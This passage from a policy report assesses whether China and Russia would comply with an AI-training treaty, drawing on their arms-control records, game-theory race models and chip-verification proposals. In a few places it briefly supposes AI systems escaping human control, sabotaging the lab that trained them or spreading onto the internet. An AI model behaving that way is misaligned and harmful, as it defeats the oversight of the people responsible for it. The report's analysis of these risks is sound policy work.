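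New START was an exception in Russia's compliance record even before Russia suspended the treaty. In June 2020, an American envoy listed nine Russian compliance failures and named New START as the only positive finding, according to The Washington Times (2020). Russia has also broken some promises openly. It annexed Crimea in 2014, although it had promised in the 1994 Budapest Memorandum to respect Ukraine's borders and Ukraine had given up the Soviet nuclear warheads on its territory.

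### China

China's early record on nuclear exports was bad. It stayed outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) until 1992, and American officials believe it had given Pakistan a bomb design by then. Even after it joined, a Chinese state company sold Pakistan ring magnets for the centrifuges that enrich uranium. Washington threatened sanctions, and in 1996 Beijing promised not to help nuclear facilities that international inspectors could not visit. The next year it promised to end its nuclear cooperation with Iran and dropped a plan to build a uranium conversion plant there. China had fairly strong reasons to improve, because it wanted American reactors and better relations with Washington.

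Missile exports were harder to stop. China promised in 1992 to follow the guidelines of the Missile Technology Control Regime, a voluntary arrangement among exporting countries, and promised again in 2000 after repeated American sanctions. Chinese traders nevertheless kept supplying Iran with missile parts. American prosecutors charged one of them, Li Fangwei, in 2014, and China has never handed him over. It is unclear how far Beijing tolerates such traders and how far it fails to control them.

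The American case against China on biological weapons is much weaker than the one against Russia. The U.S. State Department assesses that China had an offensive programme from the 1950s until at least the late 1980s, which would have continued after China joined the Biological Weapons Convention in 1984. China has filed the convention's voluntary yearly disclosures since 1989 but has never mentioned that programme in them. The department is also concerned about Chinese military research on marine toxins, although such research can have medical uses. It could not determine whether China fully complies with the chemical weapons ban.

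China probably gave up more by agreeing to stop nuclear testing than through any other arms control commitment. It signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996 but, like the United States, has not ratified it. The treaty is not in force, so China's obligations rest on its own testing moratorium and on its signature, which under general treaty law obliges it not to defeat the treaty's purpose. By 1996 China had carried out 45 nuclear tests and the United States more than 1,000, so a ban left the Americans with far more test data for designing and maintaining weapons. China accepted that disadvantage, which is relevant to whether it might accept a limit on AI that leaves it behind.

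In *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*, DiNanno (2026) alleged that China had cheated by conducting a secret nuclear explosion on 22 June 2020. He said the military had used decoupling, which means setting off the device in a way that weakens the seismic signal, usually inside a large underground cavity. China's disarmament ambassador replied that his country had "never" violated the treaty, according to Associated Press' *US sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test* (2026).

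The organisation that runs the treaty's monitoring network checked its data and found two very small seismic events that day, 12 seconds apart. But the network can identify a nuclear explosion only above roughly 500 tonnes of TNT equivalent, and both events were far below that. The organisation's head said that the data alone could not establish the cause, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026). The treaty provides for on-site inspections to settle such questions, but only once it is in force. The timing of the accusation is also a reason for some caution. The State Department's unclassified report of April 2025 had found no new problems with the testing moratoria, and the public accusation came after President Trump had called for American tests "on an equal basis". The accusation may still be true, but for now the two seismic events are the only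 public evidence for it.

China was far more open about rejecting the South China Sea award. In 1996 it ratified the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which gives coastal states rights up to 200 nautical miles from shore and requires arbitration of many disputes. The Philippines brought a case in 2013. In 2016 the tribunal ruled that China had no legal basis for historic rights to resources across most of the sea, and that it had violated Philippine rights by fishing, obstructing Filipino fishermen and building on Mischief Reef. China refused to take part, saying that the dispute was really about sovereignty and sea boundaries, which it had excluded from arbitration in 2006. It called the award "null and void" and kept the artificial islands. It has faced few consequences for keeping them beyond damage to its reputation and closer military ties between Manila and Washington.

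China has a more mixed record at the World Trade Organization (WTO). It usually changes the specific measure after losing a case. For example, it set export quotas on rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics, and removed them within months of losing a case in 2014. But WTO rulings normally provide no compensation for past damage, so China kept the benefits of several years of quotas. It has also complied very slowly when a ruling threatened a favoured company. It lost a case over electronic payments in 2012, but no American card network won approval to clear domestic payments until 2020.

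The larger complaint is about subsidies and state control of companies, which WTO rules cover poorly. China reported no subsidies from its provincial and local governments until 2016, fifteen years after it joined. Trade lawyers look at how China responds to rulings, while American trade officials look at its whole economy, so the lawyers tend to judge China more favourably and both groups can be right. In November 2026 the United States was still accusing China of falling short on pledges from the previous year about farm purchases and rare earths, according to Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit With Nuclear Arms Control*.

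The most instructive Chinese case for AI may be CFC-11, an ozone-damaging gas that factories once used widely to make insulating foam. The Montreal Protocol required developing countries to stop producing it by 2010, and China reported that it had finished early. In 2018 Montzka and colleagues estimated in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or roughly a quarter, since 2012, which meant that somebody was making the gas again.

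To locate the source, scientists used weather models and air samples from monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan, which receive air that has passed over eastern China. *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (2019) found that emissions from the region were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, which explained at least 40 to 60 percent of the global increase. The rise came mostly from around Shandong and Hebei provinces. Investigators from an environmental group had meanwhile visited Chinese foam makers, many of whom freely admitted that they used the gas because it was cheap.

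Chinese officials disputed the scale but sent inspectors to the factories and tightened enforcement. Park and colleagues showed in *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* (2021) that emissions from eastern China had dropped to about 5,000 tonnes by 2019, no higher than before the surge. There is no good evidence that Beijing ordered or wanted the violation. It failed to notice or stop its own companies for about six years, then dealt with them quite quickly once foreigners measured the problem. An AI agreement would also depend on governments controlling companies, but in this case foam makers had substitutes for CFC-11, and Beijing gave up almost nothing by enforcing the rule.

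### China's refusal to limit its nuclear arsenal

China has never joined an agreement limiting strategic nuclear weapons, according to NTI's *The End of New START*. It has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each. China says the two larger powers must make deep cuts before it accepts limits. When the United States called for wider talks in February 2026, China's disarmament ambassador said China would not take part "at this stage". The Arms Control Association's *NPT Review Conference Falls at Last Hurdle* reports that in April the head of disarmament at China's foreign ministry said China had "no interest" in the American proposal, which he saw as an attempt to shift responsibility onto others.

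Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 for their countries' first three-way summit. Kang reports that China still insisted on the same order of steps. The leaders promised talks on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, and Xi proposed a crisis communication mechanism, but they announced no limits. In the Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks*, Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association said the meeting could at best begin a process leading to sustained negotiations. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin conclude historic summit* (2026), the joint declaration committed them to "upholding strategic stability", which does not require any state to give up a warhead.

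China broke no promise by refusing to join nuclear arms limits, but its refusal still affected other countries' treaties. DiNanno argues that China used American and Russian restraint to expand its own arsenal at a historic pace. China's demand that its rivals cut first has a reasonable basis, since an equal freeze would lock in an arsenal roughly an eighth the size of theirs. The demand is also convenient, because those cuts are unlikely to happen soon and China can keep building in the meantime. Beijing might make the same demand about AI and ask the United States to give up its lead first.

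### What a compliance record proves

These cases made headlines, and listing them makes both countries look worse than a full count would. Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued in *On Compliance* (1993) that most states keep most of their treaty obligations most of the time. Governments negotiate treaties to suit their interests, so they rarely sign ones they would want to break. Officials also save time by following an established rule instead of weighing the pros and cons each time, and they generally feel some duty to keep a promise.

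Chayes and Chayes argued that states usually break treaties because the text is vague, because they lack the means to carry it out, or because circumstances change faster than the rules. They therefore preferred to manage violations through reporting, technical help and discussion, and thought sanctions were usually costly and ineffective. The CFC-11 case fits this view fairly well, since Beijing had trouble supervising thousands of small factories and better monitoring helped to solve the problem. The Soviet biological weapons programme doesn't fit it at all, because Soviet officials understood what the convention meant.

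George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom accepted that compliance with treaties was high but thought this proved little, because states choose which treaties to sign. Their reply, *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), defined a treaty's depth as how far it makes a state depart from what it would have done without the treaty. A government can easily keep a shallow treaty because it requires little change. In a deep treaty, each party gains more by cheating while the others comply, so the parties need stronger punishments to enforce it. A state with a perfect compliance record may have signed only shallow treaties.

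New START shows how hard it can be to judge how much a treaty changes a state's behavior. When the treaty took effect in 2011, Russia declared 1,537 deployed warheads, which was already below the limit, whereas the United States still had to cut. Russia's count then rose above the limit, to 1,796 by September 2016, which was allowed before the deadline. It fell to 1,444 by February 2018, when the limit became binding. Either Russia had planned that fall all along as it retired old missiles, or the treaty held it back, and inspections could verify the count but not determine which explanation was right.

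Jana von Stein examined the same problem statistically in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005). Members of the International Monetary Fund that accept Article VIII of its charter promise not to restrict payments for trade and other current transactions. Beth Simmons had found that these countries imposed fewer restrictions afterwards, which suggested that the promise constrained them. Von Stein replied that countries tended to sign once they were already able and willing to comply. After she adjusted for what led them to sign, including factors that researchers could not observe directly, most of the apparent effect disappeared. She concluded that the commitment had mainly screened for countries that would have complied anyway. In a reply the same year, Simmons and Daniel Hopkins compared signatories with similar non-signatories and still found some constraining effect.

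A limit on frontier AI training would require China and Russia to give up something valuable, since both governments want powerful AI and would have to stop work they might otherwise fund. Their high rate of compliance with postal and aviation treaties, for example, is therefore almost no evidence that they would comply with such a limit. The relevant cases are the few in which complying meant a similar sacrifice, and in those Russia's record looks much worse than China's. But China has accepted fewer arms limits that required such a sacrifice, so it has had fewer chances to cheat on one.

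Any such count also misses violations that nobody has found. A researcher scoring Soviet compliance in 1978 would probably have said that the country was keeping the Biological Weapons Convention, although it was secretly running a biological weapons program at the time.

### Does China keep the benefits and avoid the duties?

American opponents of an AI agreement often say that the record on earlier agreements proves China and Russia would not comply. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, claim that China takes the benefits of trade agreements and uses state power to stop others from enforcing its obligations. They think it would do the same with AI, with American companies obeying the limits because courts would enforce them, while the Communist Party made sure that nobody in China obeyed them. Their concrete example for the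 trade claim is an article about the decline of Lucent, an American maker of telecoms equipment.

China's record gives mixed support to the claim that it takes a treaty's benefits and avoids its obligations. The strongest support comes from the South China Sea, where China claims its own 200-mile zones under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea but rejects the arbitration that comes with it. China's record at the WTO supports the claim in part. China gained enormously from access to foreign markets while it hid subsidies and delayed opening some of its own markets, but the WTO's ruling on rare earths led it to change its policy. A clear counterexample is China's response to emissions of CFC-11, a chemical banned under the Montreal Protocol, because enforcement inside China improved without any foreign court to compel it.

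China's refusal to accept nuclear limits is also evidence against the claim that it signs treaties in order to cheat. A government planning to cheat should have been glad to sign a nuclear treaty, let its rivals disarm and build weapons in secret. Sceptics could reply that China avoids nuclear treaties because they come with inspectors, but China joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and has hosted several hundred inspections under it. Negotiators could test the sceptics' explanation by proposing two AI agreements, one with weak verification and one with strong verification. If the sceptics are right, China should welcome the first and resist the second.

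*AI Dialogue with China*, from the free-market R Street Institute, makes a more careful argument. It supports talks but opposes binding limits, because a party can either leave openly and build, as Japan did with battleships, or stay and cheat in secret, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons. It adds that South Africa and Iraq also hid biological programmes. These dangers are real, and Russia has both left treaties openly and cheated in secret. However, none of the examples is Chinese, so they support distrust of hard-to-verify treaties in general more than distrust of China.

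The table below sorts the cases by how much the state would have given up by complying and how easily outsiders could detect a violation. The ratings are rough, and hindsight makes the cases look neater than they were. The two states cheated secretly mostly where detection was hard, even when complying would have meant giving up little. Where everyone could see what they did, they either complied or broke the rule openly, and the open breaches were mainly over territory. Both countries would give up a lot by complying with a training limit. Very large data centres would probably be among the easier cases to detect, and secret research on algorithms among the harder ones.

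| Case | Stakes | Detection | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet destruction of INF missiles | High | Easy | The Soviet Union complied under inspection |
| New START warhead limit (Russia) | High | Easy with inspections, harder after 2020 | Russia complied, then may have slightly exceeded the limit in 2024 |
| Ukraine's borders (Russia) | High | Easy | Russia broke its promise openly |
| South China Sea award (China) | High | Easy | China rejected it openly |
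| Biological weapons (Soviet Union) | High | Hard | The Soviet Union cheated from the start |
| 9M729 missile (Russia) | High | Hard | Russia cheated, and the US accused it publicly several years later |
| Very small nuclear tests (China) | High | Hard | The US alleges a test in 2020, and China denies it |
| Declared chemical stockpile (Russia) | Lower | Easy | Russia destroyed it under inspection |
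| WTO rulings (China) | Lower | Easy | China usually complied, often late |
| Nerve agents for poisonings (Russia) | Lower | Hard | Western governments blame Russia, which denies it |
| Missile exports (China) | Lower | Hard | Chinese traders kept selling despite Beijing's promises |
| CFC-11 production (China) | Lower | Hard at first | Companies cheated, and Beijing acted after scientists traced the gas |

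## When complying pays and when cheating pays

The rewards and dangers of cheating on a treaty may outweigh a government's view of the existing international order when it decides whether to comply. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, lets us set that view aside and compare what the government would gain or lose from complying and from cheating.

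### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

Suppose two rival states can each pause frontier training or race ahead. If both pause, each gains 10, because they avoid the cost and tension of a race. A state that races alone gains 100 by dominating the other, which loses 20. If both race, neither gains anything. The numbers are invented, and the table shows the results for one of the two states:

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
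|---|---|---|
| **Pause** | 10 | −20 |
| **Race** | 100 | 0 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each state does better by racing, whether its rival pauses (a payoff of 100 instead of 10) or races (0 instead of −20). Both therefore race and get 0, although both would get 10 if they paused. A promise to pause doesn't help, because each state would still do better by breaking it.

Now suppose both governments believe that any race carries a 20 percent chance of an AI system escaping human control, and that this would cost each of them 500 no matter who built the system:

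| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Pause** | 10 | −116 |
| **Race** | −20 | −100 |

Racing alone is now worse for a state than pausing together with its rival, so a state that trusts its rival to pause will pause too. A state that expects its rival to race will still race, because it faces the danger either way and would rather not lose the race as well. This is a stag hunt, named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if everyone stays at his post, while each is tempted to chase a passing hare. A treaty can work in this situation simply by convincing each side that the other will pause, an assurance that would make cheating more tempting in a prisoner's dilemma.

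With these numbers, the first game becomes the second once the governments believe the danger is above 15 percent. In a third case, two racing states are more dangerous than one, for instance because each cuts corners to keep up. If the danger rose to 30 percent when both raced, a government whose rival raced would get −150 from racing and −116 from pausing, so each government would pause without a treaty.

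Much of the debate about AI agreements is about which of these games the great powers are playing. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who called an international safety treaty "fanciful" in 2024. He reasoned that governments worried enough to sign one would also see that falling a few months behind could leave them behind permanently.

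*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) starts from much the same premises and reaches the opposite conclusion. It assumes that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states care most about survival. On those assumptions, a race would raise the risk of war between great powers, loss of control of the AI, and damage to liberal democracy. The paper therefore describes the situation as a trust dilemma, in which cooperation is the better strategy. The risk to liberal democracy would matter little to Beijing and Moscow. But even a leader who trusts his scientists to control the system should worry that a frightened rival might attack before it is finished.

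### What repeated play changes

The tables describe a single choice, but the parties to a treaty choose repeatedly whether to comply. This usually helps cooperation, because a state that cheats can expect its rivals to respond.

Suppose mutual restraint is worth 10 a year to each side. Cheating brings 30 in the first year, after which the treaty collapses and both sides get nothing. A government that values each year at 90 percent of the one before would value continued restraint at 100 in total, far more than the 30 from cheating. A government would cheat only if it valued each year at less than two-thirds of the one before, as a leader who expected to lose power soon might. This logic helped nuclear arms control, because a few dozen hidden missiles would have gained either superpower very little, and the other could have built more in response.

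This protection disappears if breakout would give a state lasting dominance. If that dominance were worth 30 a year, the same government would value it at 300 in total, and its rivals could not punish it. Greater patience would not help, since a more patient government also values lasting dominance more. If both sides expect the decisive moment around a certain date, each has a reason to cheat shortly before it.

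*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models what happens when the game does continue. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, while safety research advances at a steady, slower speed. Once the leading firm's technology gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm earns more as its own technology improves and less as its rival's does.

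They looked for equilibria, combinations of strategies that neither firm would want to change alone. The result depends on λ, roughly the rate at which a race would bring disaster:

- If λ is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain a lasting slowdown.
- If λ is between that value and (1 − *g*)α, racing and keeping pace with safety are both equilibria.
- If λ is above (1 − *g*)α, racing regardless of what happens is no longer an equilibrium, but keeping pace is.

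Here α measures how strongly a firm's own progress raises its profits, β how strongly its rival's progress lowers them, and *g* how fast safety advances as a share of full racing speed. In one example α is 2, β is 1 and *g* is one half, which puts the two boundaries at 0.5 and 1. At a danger of 0.9 both firms would prefer the slowdown. Yet a leader whose rival never slows down earns 0.340 if it slows down briefly and 0.345 if it doesn't, so it keeps racing. The zone between the boundaries is a stag hunt, where a slowdown depends on trust between the firms, and it widens as each has more to fear from the other's progress (a larger β).

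In the middle zone, each firm can keep the other in line by threatening to race forever after any violation. The threat weakens if a firm can hide its progress, because it builds a lead before its rival reacts and then keeps it. If the rival's reaction is delayed beyond a certain point, the slowdown collapses unless the danger is high enough to deter racing by itself. When AI is already far ahead of safety, the leader prefers to keep racing because it would give up too much by waiting for safety to catch up. Governments that postpone an agreement may therefore find it harder to reach.

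Fudenberg and Koh modelled firms, though they think their results might apply to the United States and China. Their model leaves out the prize that worries Aschenbrenner most, because neither firm can eliminate the other.

In January 2026 the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, both said they would favour a pause if all their competitors paused too. Amodei added that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) opens with these remarks. In its model, a firm that stops developing can never restart. If the danger eventually outweighs the profits and each firm sees at once when the other stops, both stop in time to avoid an endless race. If each firm takes long enough to learn that the other has stopped, racing until disaster strikes can also be an equilibrium. Racing is the only equilibrium when each firm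 strongly suspects that the other is irrational and will never stop.

Faster detection can also backfire in that model. When trust is moderate, it gives each firm a reason to keep going until it has seen the other stop. Stopping first makes sense again only when detection becomes even faster.

### A condition for compliance

A simple formula brings these considerations together. It is only an illustration, since nobody can measure most of its terms. Assuming that its rivals keep the agreement, a state complies when

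*R* ≥ (1 − *p*)[(1 − *q*)*T* − *qL*] + *p*(*N* − *S*)

The left side is what the state gets by complying, and the right side is what it can expect from cheating:

- *R* is the value of mutual restraint.
- *p* is the chance that others detect the cheating in time to stop a breakout.
- *T* is the gain from a successful breakout.
- *q* is the chance that the forbidden system harms its own maker, and *L* is that loss.
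- *N* is the value of the open race that follows detection.
- *S* is the penalty for getting caught.

If *R* = 10, *T* = 100, *N* = 0 and *S* = 5, and the government sees no danger in the system itself (*q* = 0), the state cheats when *p* is below about 0.86. At *p* = 0.8, cheating is worth 0.2 × 100 − 0.8 × 5 = 16, which is more than the 10 it gets by complying. At *p* = 0.9, cheating is worth only 5.5, so the state complies.

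If the government thinks there is a 10 percent chance of a disaster, which it values at −500, an undetected breakout is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 = 40 instead of 100. At *p* = 0.8, cheating is then worth 4 and the state complies, even though its rivals monitor it no more closely than before.

The next table shows how the detection threshold moves when one thing changes and everything else stays as in the first example:

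| Change | Chance of timely detection needed |
|---|---|
| None | 0.86 |
| Restraint is worth 20 instead of 10 | 0.76 |
| The system has a 10 percent chance of causing a loss of 500 | 0.67 |
| The penalty is 50 instead of 5 | 0.60 |
| Breakout is worth 30 instead of 100 | 0.57 |
| Breakout is worth 15 instead of 100 | 0.25 |

Under this formula, detection counts only if it comes in time. Washington publicly accused Russia over the 9M729 missile several years after the first flights, and a similar delay over a breakout would count as a failure to detect it. How high *p* could be in practice depends on inspections, intelligence and what the state is trying to hide.

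Governments act on their own estimates of every term. A government that wrongly thinks its system is harmless will act as if *q* were zero. A government that suspects its rival is cheating will value restraint at well below 10 and may cheat to protect itself.

### What models of AI races have found

Most formal models of AI races do not include a treaty. They describe what states or developers would do without one, which helps in estimating *N*, *q* and *T*.

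*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is one of the earliest models. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. A team can move faster by taking fewer precautions, and the winner's precautions determine the chance of disaster. Suppose two teams each consider the other's success as bad as a disaster, and dropping all precautions speeds a team up as much as the largest possible advantage in skill. If nobody knows how capable any team is, the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams, it is 80 percent. If the two teams are only half as hostile, they take full precautions and the chance of disaster falls to zero.

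Armstrong and colleagues also found that the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent if the two hostile teams know each other's capability, because a leader who sees a rival close behind cuts corners. The case for transparency can still hold, because treaty inspectors would report whether the other side is racing at all, not how close the race is. In practice an inspection might reveal both, which is a good reason to limit what inspectors see.

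The teams in that model cannot stop, and the harm from a disaster can never exceed the value of victory. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) changes both assumptions. Two states choose between pausing and racing, and the harm from a catastrophe can exceed the value of victory. If a racing state wins, the chance of catastrophe is 15 percent, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. Both states race when they perceive the harm as low and pause when they perceive it as very high. In between, they face a trust game much like the stag hunt.

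Their formulas give the following boundaries for two equally capable states. The cost of catastrophe is a multiple of the value of winning safely:

| Situation | Both race if the cost is below | Both pause even without trust if it is above |
|---|---|---|
| The winner takes everything | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| The winner gets a smaller advantage (0.7 instead of 1) | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| The winner takes everything, but the outcome is twice as uncertain | 0.8 | 2.2 |

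Getting both states to pause is harder when one is ahead. If the leader has a 73 percent chance of winning when both states make the same choice, it would match a pause once the cost passes about 0.4. The trailing state would match one only once the cost passes about 2.8, because racing is its best chance of overtaking the leader.

Roussel and colleagues think the conditions for a moratorium may be closer to being met than people assume, because concern about AI is rising. Their evidence for this is fairly weak. It is mostly Western polls, open letters, summits and an American executive order that President Trump revoked in 2025, and it shows little about what Chinese or Russian leaders believe. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a moratorium. In the paper's model, a state that pauses can still win,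 more slowly but with no risk of catastrophe, which makes pausing look more attractive than a ban lasting decades would be.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study from the think tank RAND, models two countries that each choose between a normal and an accelerated programme to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defines AGI as AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. The basic model assumes that exactly one country will develop AGI, so neither can prevent it altogether. The countries tend to accelerate when the benefit of being first exceeds the risks they perceive. When the risks are greater, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. Another RAND study, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), similarly suggests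 that risks which build up over time, such as misuse and proliferation, could create conditions for cooperation.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a much bleaker result. In its model, competitors deploy AGI too early "regardless of how large the catastrophe is". The second table in this section suggests how that can happen. When the rival races, a state faces the same 20 percent risk of disaster whether it races or pauses. Raising the loss from disaster from 500 to 5,000 would make both results far worse, but racing would still be slightly better. Fear of disaster gives a state reason to pause only if pausing makes disaster less likely, either because its rival will pause too or because one racer is safer than two.

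That condition is easier to meet when the danger falls mainly on whoever takes the risk. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race over many rounds in which developers who ignore safety move faster but bear the risk themselves. A careful developer can then avoid the danger, whatever its rivals do. Frontier AI probably involves both risks that fall mostly on the developer, such as a model sabotaging the laboratory that trained it, and risks that fall on everyone, such as a model escaping onto the internet.

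### Why verification reduces the gain from cheating first

Aarne and Petrie (2025) argue that the temptation to defect first from an AI agreement depends on how large a lead the defector could build before others react. They are responding to critics of such agreements, who often say the temptation would be too great. Their paper is *Part III* of a series on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", which would come from a secure processor attached to each AI chip. The processor could prove to outsiders what the chip had been doing without revealing everything about it.

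They give the value of continued cooperation as 1 and treat losing the race as worth nothing. Cheating then fails to pay if

value of winning × chance of avoiding catastrophe × chance of winning after cheating first < 1

If winning is worth 1.5 and an open race has a 10 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, a state should cheat only if doing so would give it at least a 74 percent chance of winning. With quick detection the other side restarts its own programme almost at once, so between equal rivals the chance stays near 50 percent. If the danger is above one-third, cheating doesn't pay even for a state that is certain to win the race unless catastrophe strikes. (Aarne and Petrie print a different threshold for that last case, but it doesn't follow from their own inequality.)

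By the same calculation, the leading state might refuse to join. If it had an 80 percent chance of winning an open race, it would value the race at 1.08 and stay out. It would join if it estimated the danger at 20 percent, which lowers the value to 0.96, or if the weaker side offered concessions.

The answer depends heavily on the value of winning, as Aarne and Petrie acknowledge. They chose 1.5 as a compromise, and say that a state which valued extra territory and resources in proportion to their size might put it between 2 and 10. At 2, the chance of winning has to stay below 56 percent for complying to pay. At 10, the ratio of *T* to *R* in the worked example above, it has to stay below 11 percent, and no verification system could achieve that between equal rivals. Aarne and Petrie also treat defeat by a rival as no better than catastrophe, although most governments would rather be conquered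 by humans than destroyed by machines. This assumption makes racing look worse than it is and the agreement look more stable than it is.

The comparison of two designs is useful even if one doubts the numbers. An agreement could rely on chips that only report violations, or on chips that block forbidden computations. Blocking is less safe than it sounds, because a state that secretly learned to break the locks could race ahead while its rivals' chips were still locked. With chips that only report, everyone can respond as soon as a violation is reported, but if the agreement collapsed, a great deal of computing power would be released at once, which could start a very dangerous race.

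### Would AI give a decisive advantage?

The strongest argument for cheating depends on a very large *T*. In the extreme case, the cheater gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all rivals. This might happen if AI took over AI research and turned a lead of a few months into an enormous one. The leader might then find an enemy's missile submarines, disable its command networks or build defences that made its nuclear weapons useless.

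This could happen, but each step is uncertain. Software can improve quickly, but sensors, interceptors and factories take time to build and test. During that time, a nuclear-armed rival could copy the advance, sabotage it or threaten war. Aarne and Petrie note that if verification worked in near real time, a decisive move would have to succeed extremely fast, perhaps within hours. They did not find that very plausible in 2025. A large data centre could exceed the draft agreement's training limit within hours, but a state with the forbidden model would still be far from able to disarm its rival.

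The closest historical test is the American monopoly on nuclear weapons, which lasted from 1945 until August 1949. In those years the Soviet Union tightened its hold on Eastern Europe, blockaded West Berlin and built its own bomb. The American arsenal was small at first, and Washington was unwilling to start another world war to use its advantage. The comparison is limited because an AI system might help design a better one, which an atomic bomb cannot do.

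Several newer analyses therefore treat the value of the prize as variable. Abraham and colleagues give the country that comes second a positive payoff, since it can still adopt the technology. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that supporters of racing may overestimate its benefits and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States prepare to withstand a rival's AI-enabled weapons instead of trying to win the race. If such preparations worked, they would also make breakout less rewarding. In the worked example, reducing the value of breakout from 100 to 30 lowers the required detection rate from 86 to 57 percent.

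A lead can still matter a great deal without being decisive. Aarne and Petrie point out that a state might keep a working nuclear deterrent but fall so far behind in technology and wealth that it could not cope with its rival's next inventions. A government that expected this would have a strong reason to keep a secret programme as insurance.

Governments that expect to gain more from frontier AI also tend to see it as more dangerous, because a system powerful enough to overwhelm a nuclear state would probably be very hard to control. A system that is easy to control may not offer enough advantage to justify breaking a treaty. The government most likely to cheat is therefore one that expects AI to be decisive and trusts its own engineers to control it.

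## Detection, enforcement and withdrawal

A government considering cheating on an AI agreement has to estimate how soon others would notice and how they would respond. In the earlier worked example, cheating stopped being worthwhile once rivals had about an 86 percent chance of catching it in time. Detection that reliable would be hard to achieve in China or Russia, which are vast and whose governments hide a great deal from foreigners. But frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips and a large electricity supply, which are harder to conceal than the laboratories where the Soviet Union worked on anthrax.

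*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks: inspecting declared data centres to confirm that they are doing what their operators claim, and making sure that nobody is using large numbers of undeclared chips. This RAND working paper, which draws on 18 expert interviews and had not been peer reviewed, covers projects that use thousands of chips for several months. The MIRI draft would ban much smaller runs, so not all of the paper's fairly hopeful conclusions apply to it.

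### Tracking the chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that inspectors track chips rather than rely on finding secret buildings. Only a few factories make advanced AI chips, so inspectors could count the chips as they leave. They would then count them again at the data centres that receive them and install cameras to check that none are removed. If a factory shipped 50,000 chips and inspectors could find only 45,000, the buyer would have to account for the other 5,000, even if nobody knew where they were.

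Chips sold before the count began are harder to account for. Scher and colleagues propose that national authorities collect several years of sales records from chip makers and server companies, while foreign inspectors check samples. In China, many of those records would come from Chinese firms, and the government might have a motive to alter them. Records would also be unreliable for chips smuggled in violation of American export controls.

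How serious this gap is depends on how many chips a cheater needs. The table shows the drafters' rough judgements about detection, and how long each cluster would take to reach the draft's ceiling and to finish a run a hundred times larger. It assumes the same chip speeds as the earlier table.

| H100-class chips | Could others find them? | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
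| 100 | Perhaps quite difficult below this size | 117 days | 32 years |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days | 3 years |
| 10,000 | Probably | about a day | 117 days |
| 100,000 | Yes, from its size and power use | under 3 hours | 12 days |

A state could therefore break the ceiling with a cluster that might escape notice, but it would gain little, since 10²⁴ FLOP is about a third of what DeepSeek-V3 used. To finish a 10²⁶ FLOP run within a year, it would need more than 3,000 H100s, which intelligence agencies have some chance of finding. Cheating would become harder to detect as algorithms improve. At the historical rate, the number of chips needed for the same result falls by two-thirds each year.

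### Checking what the chips do

Inspectors also have to find out whether the chips are being used to train a forbidden model or to answer customers' questions. One way is to check a sample of the work, as in a financial audit. Suppose a data centre runs 10,000 H100s for 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours, and the operator logs every job. Inspectors pick some jobs at random, re-run parts of them on a small, secure cluster that both governments trust, and check that the results match the log. Power meters give a separate estimate of how much computing took place.

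If 3 percent of the total hours were unaccounted for in the log, they would be enough for a training run of nearly 8×10²³ FLOP, just under the draft's ceiling. In a data centre ten times as large, the same percentage would allow a run far above the ceiling. The largest sites therefore need the most accurate logs, even though they are the easiest to find.

Inspectors could also make forbidden training impractical by limiting the connections between chips. Chips exchange much more data when training a model together than when answering users. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The groups could still answer users but could not efficiently train a large model together. This would need only minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors would not have to see any code. It would stop working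 if somebody found a way to train well over slow connections, which is one reason the MIRI draft restricts research on such methods.

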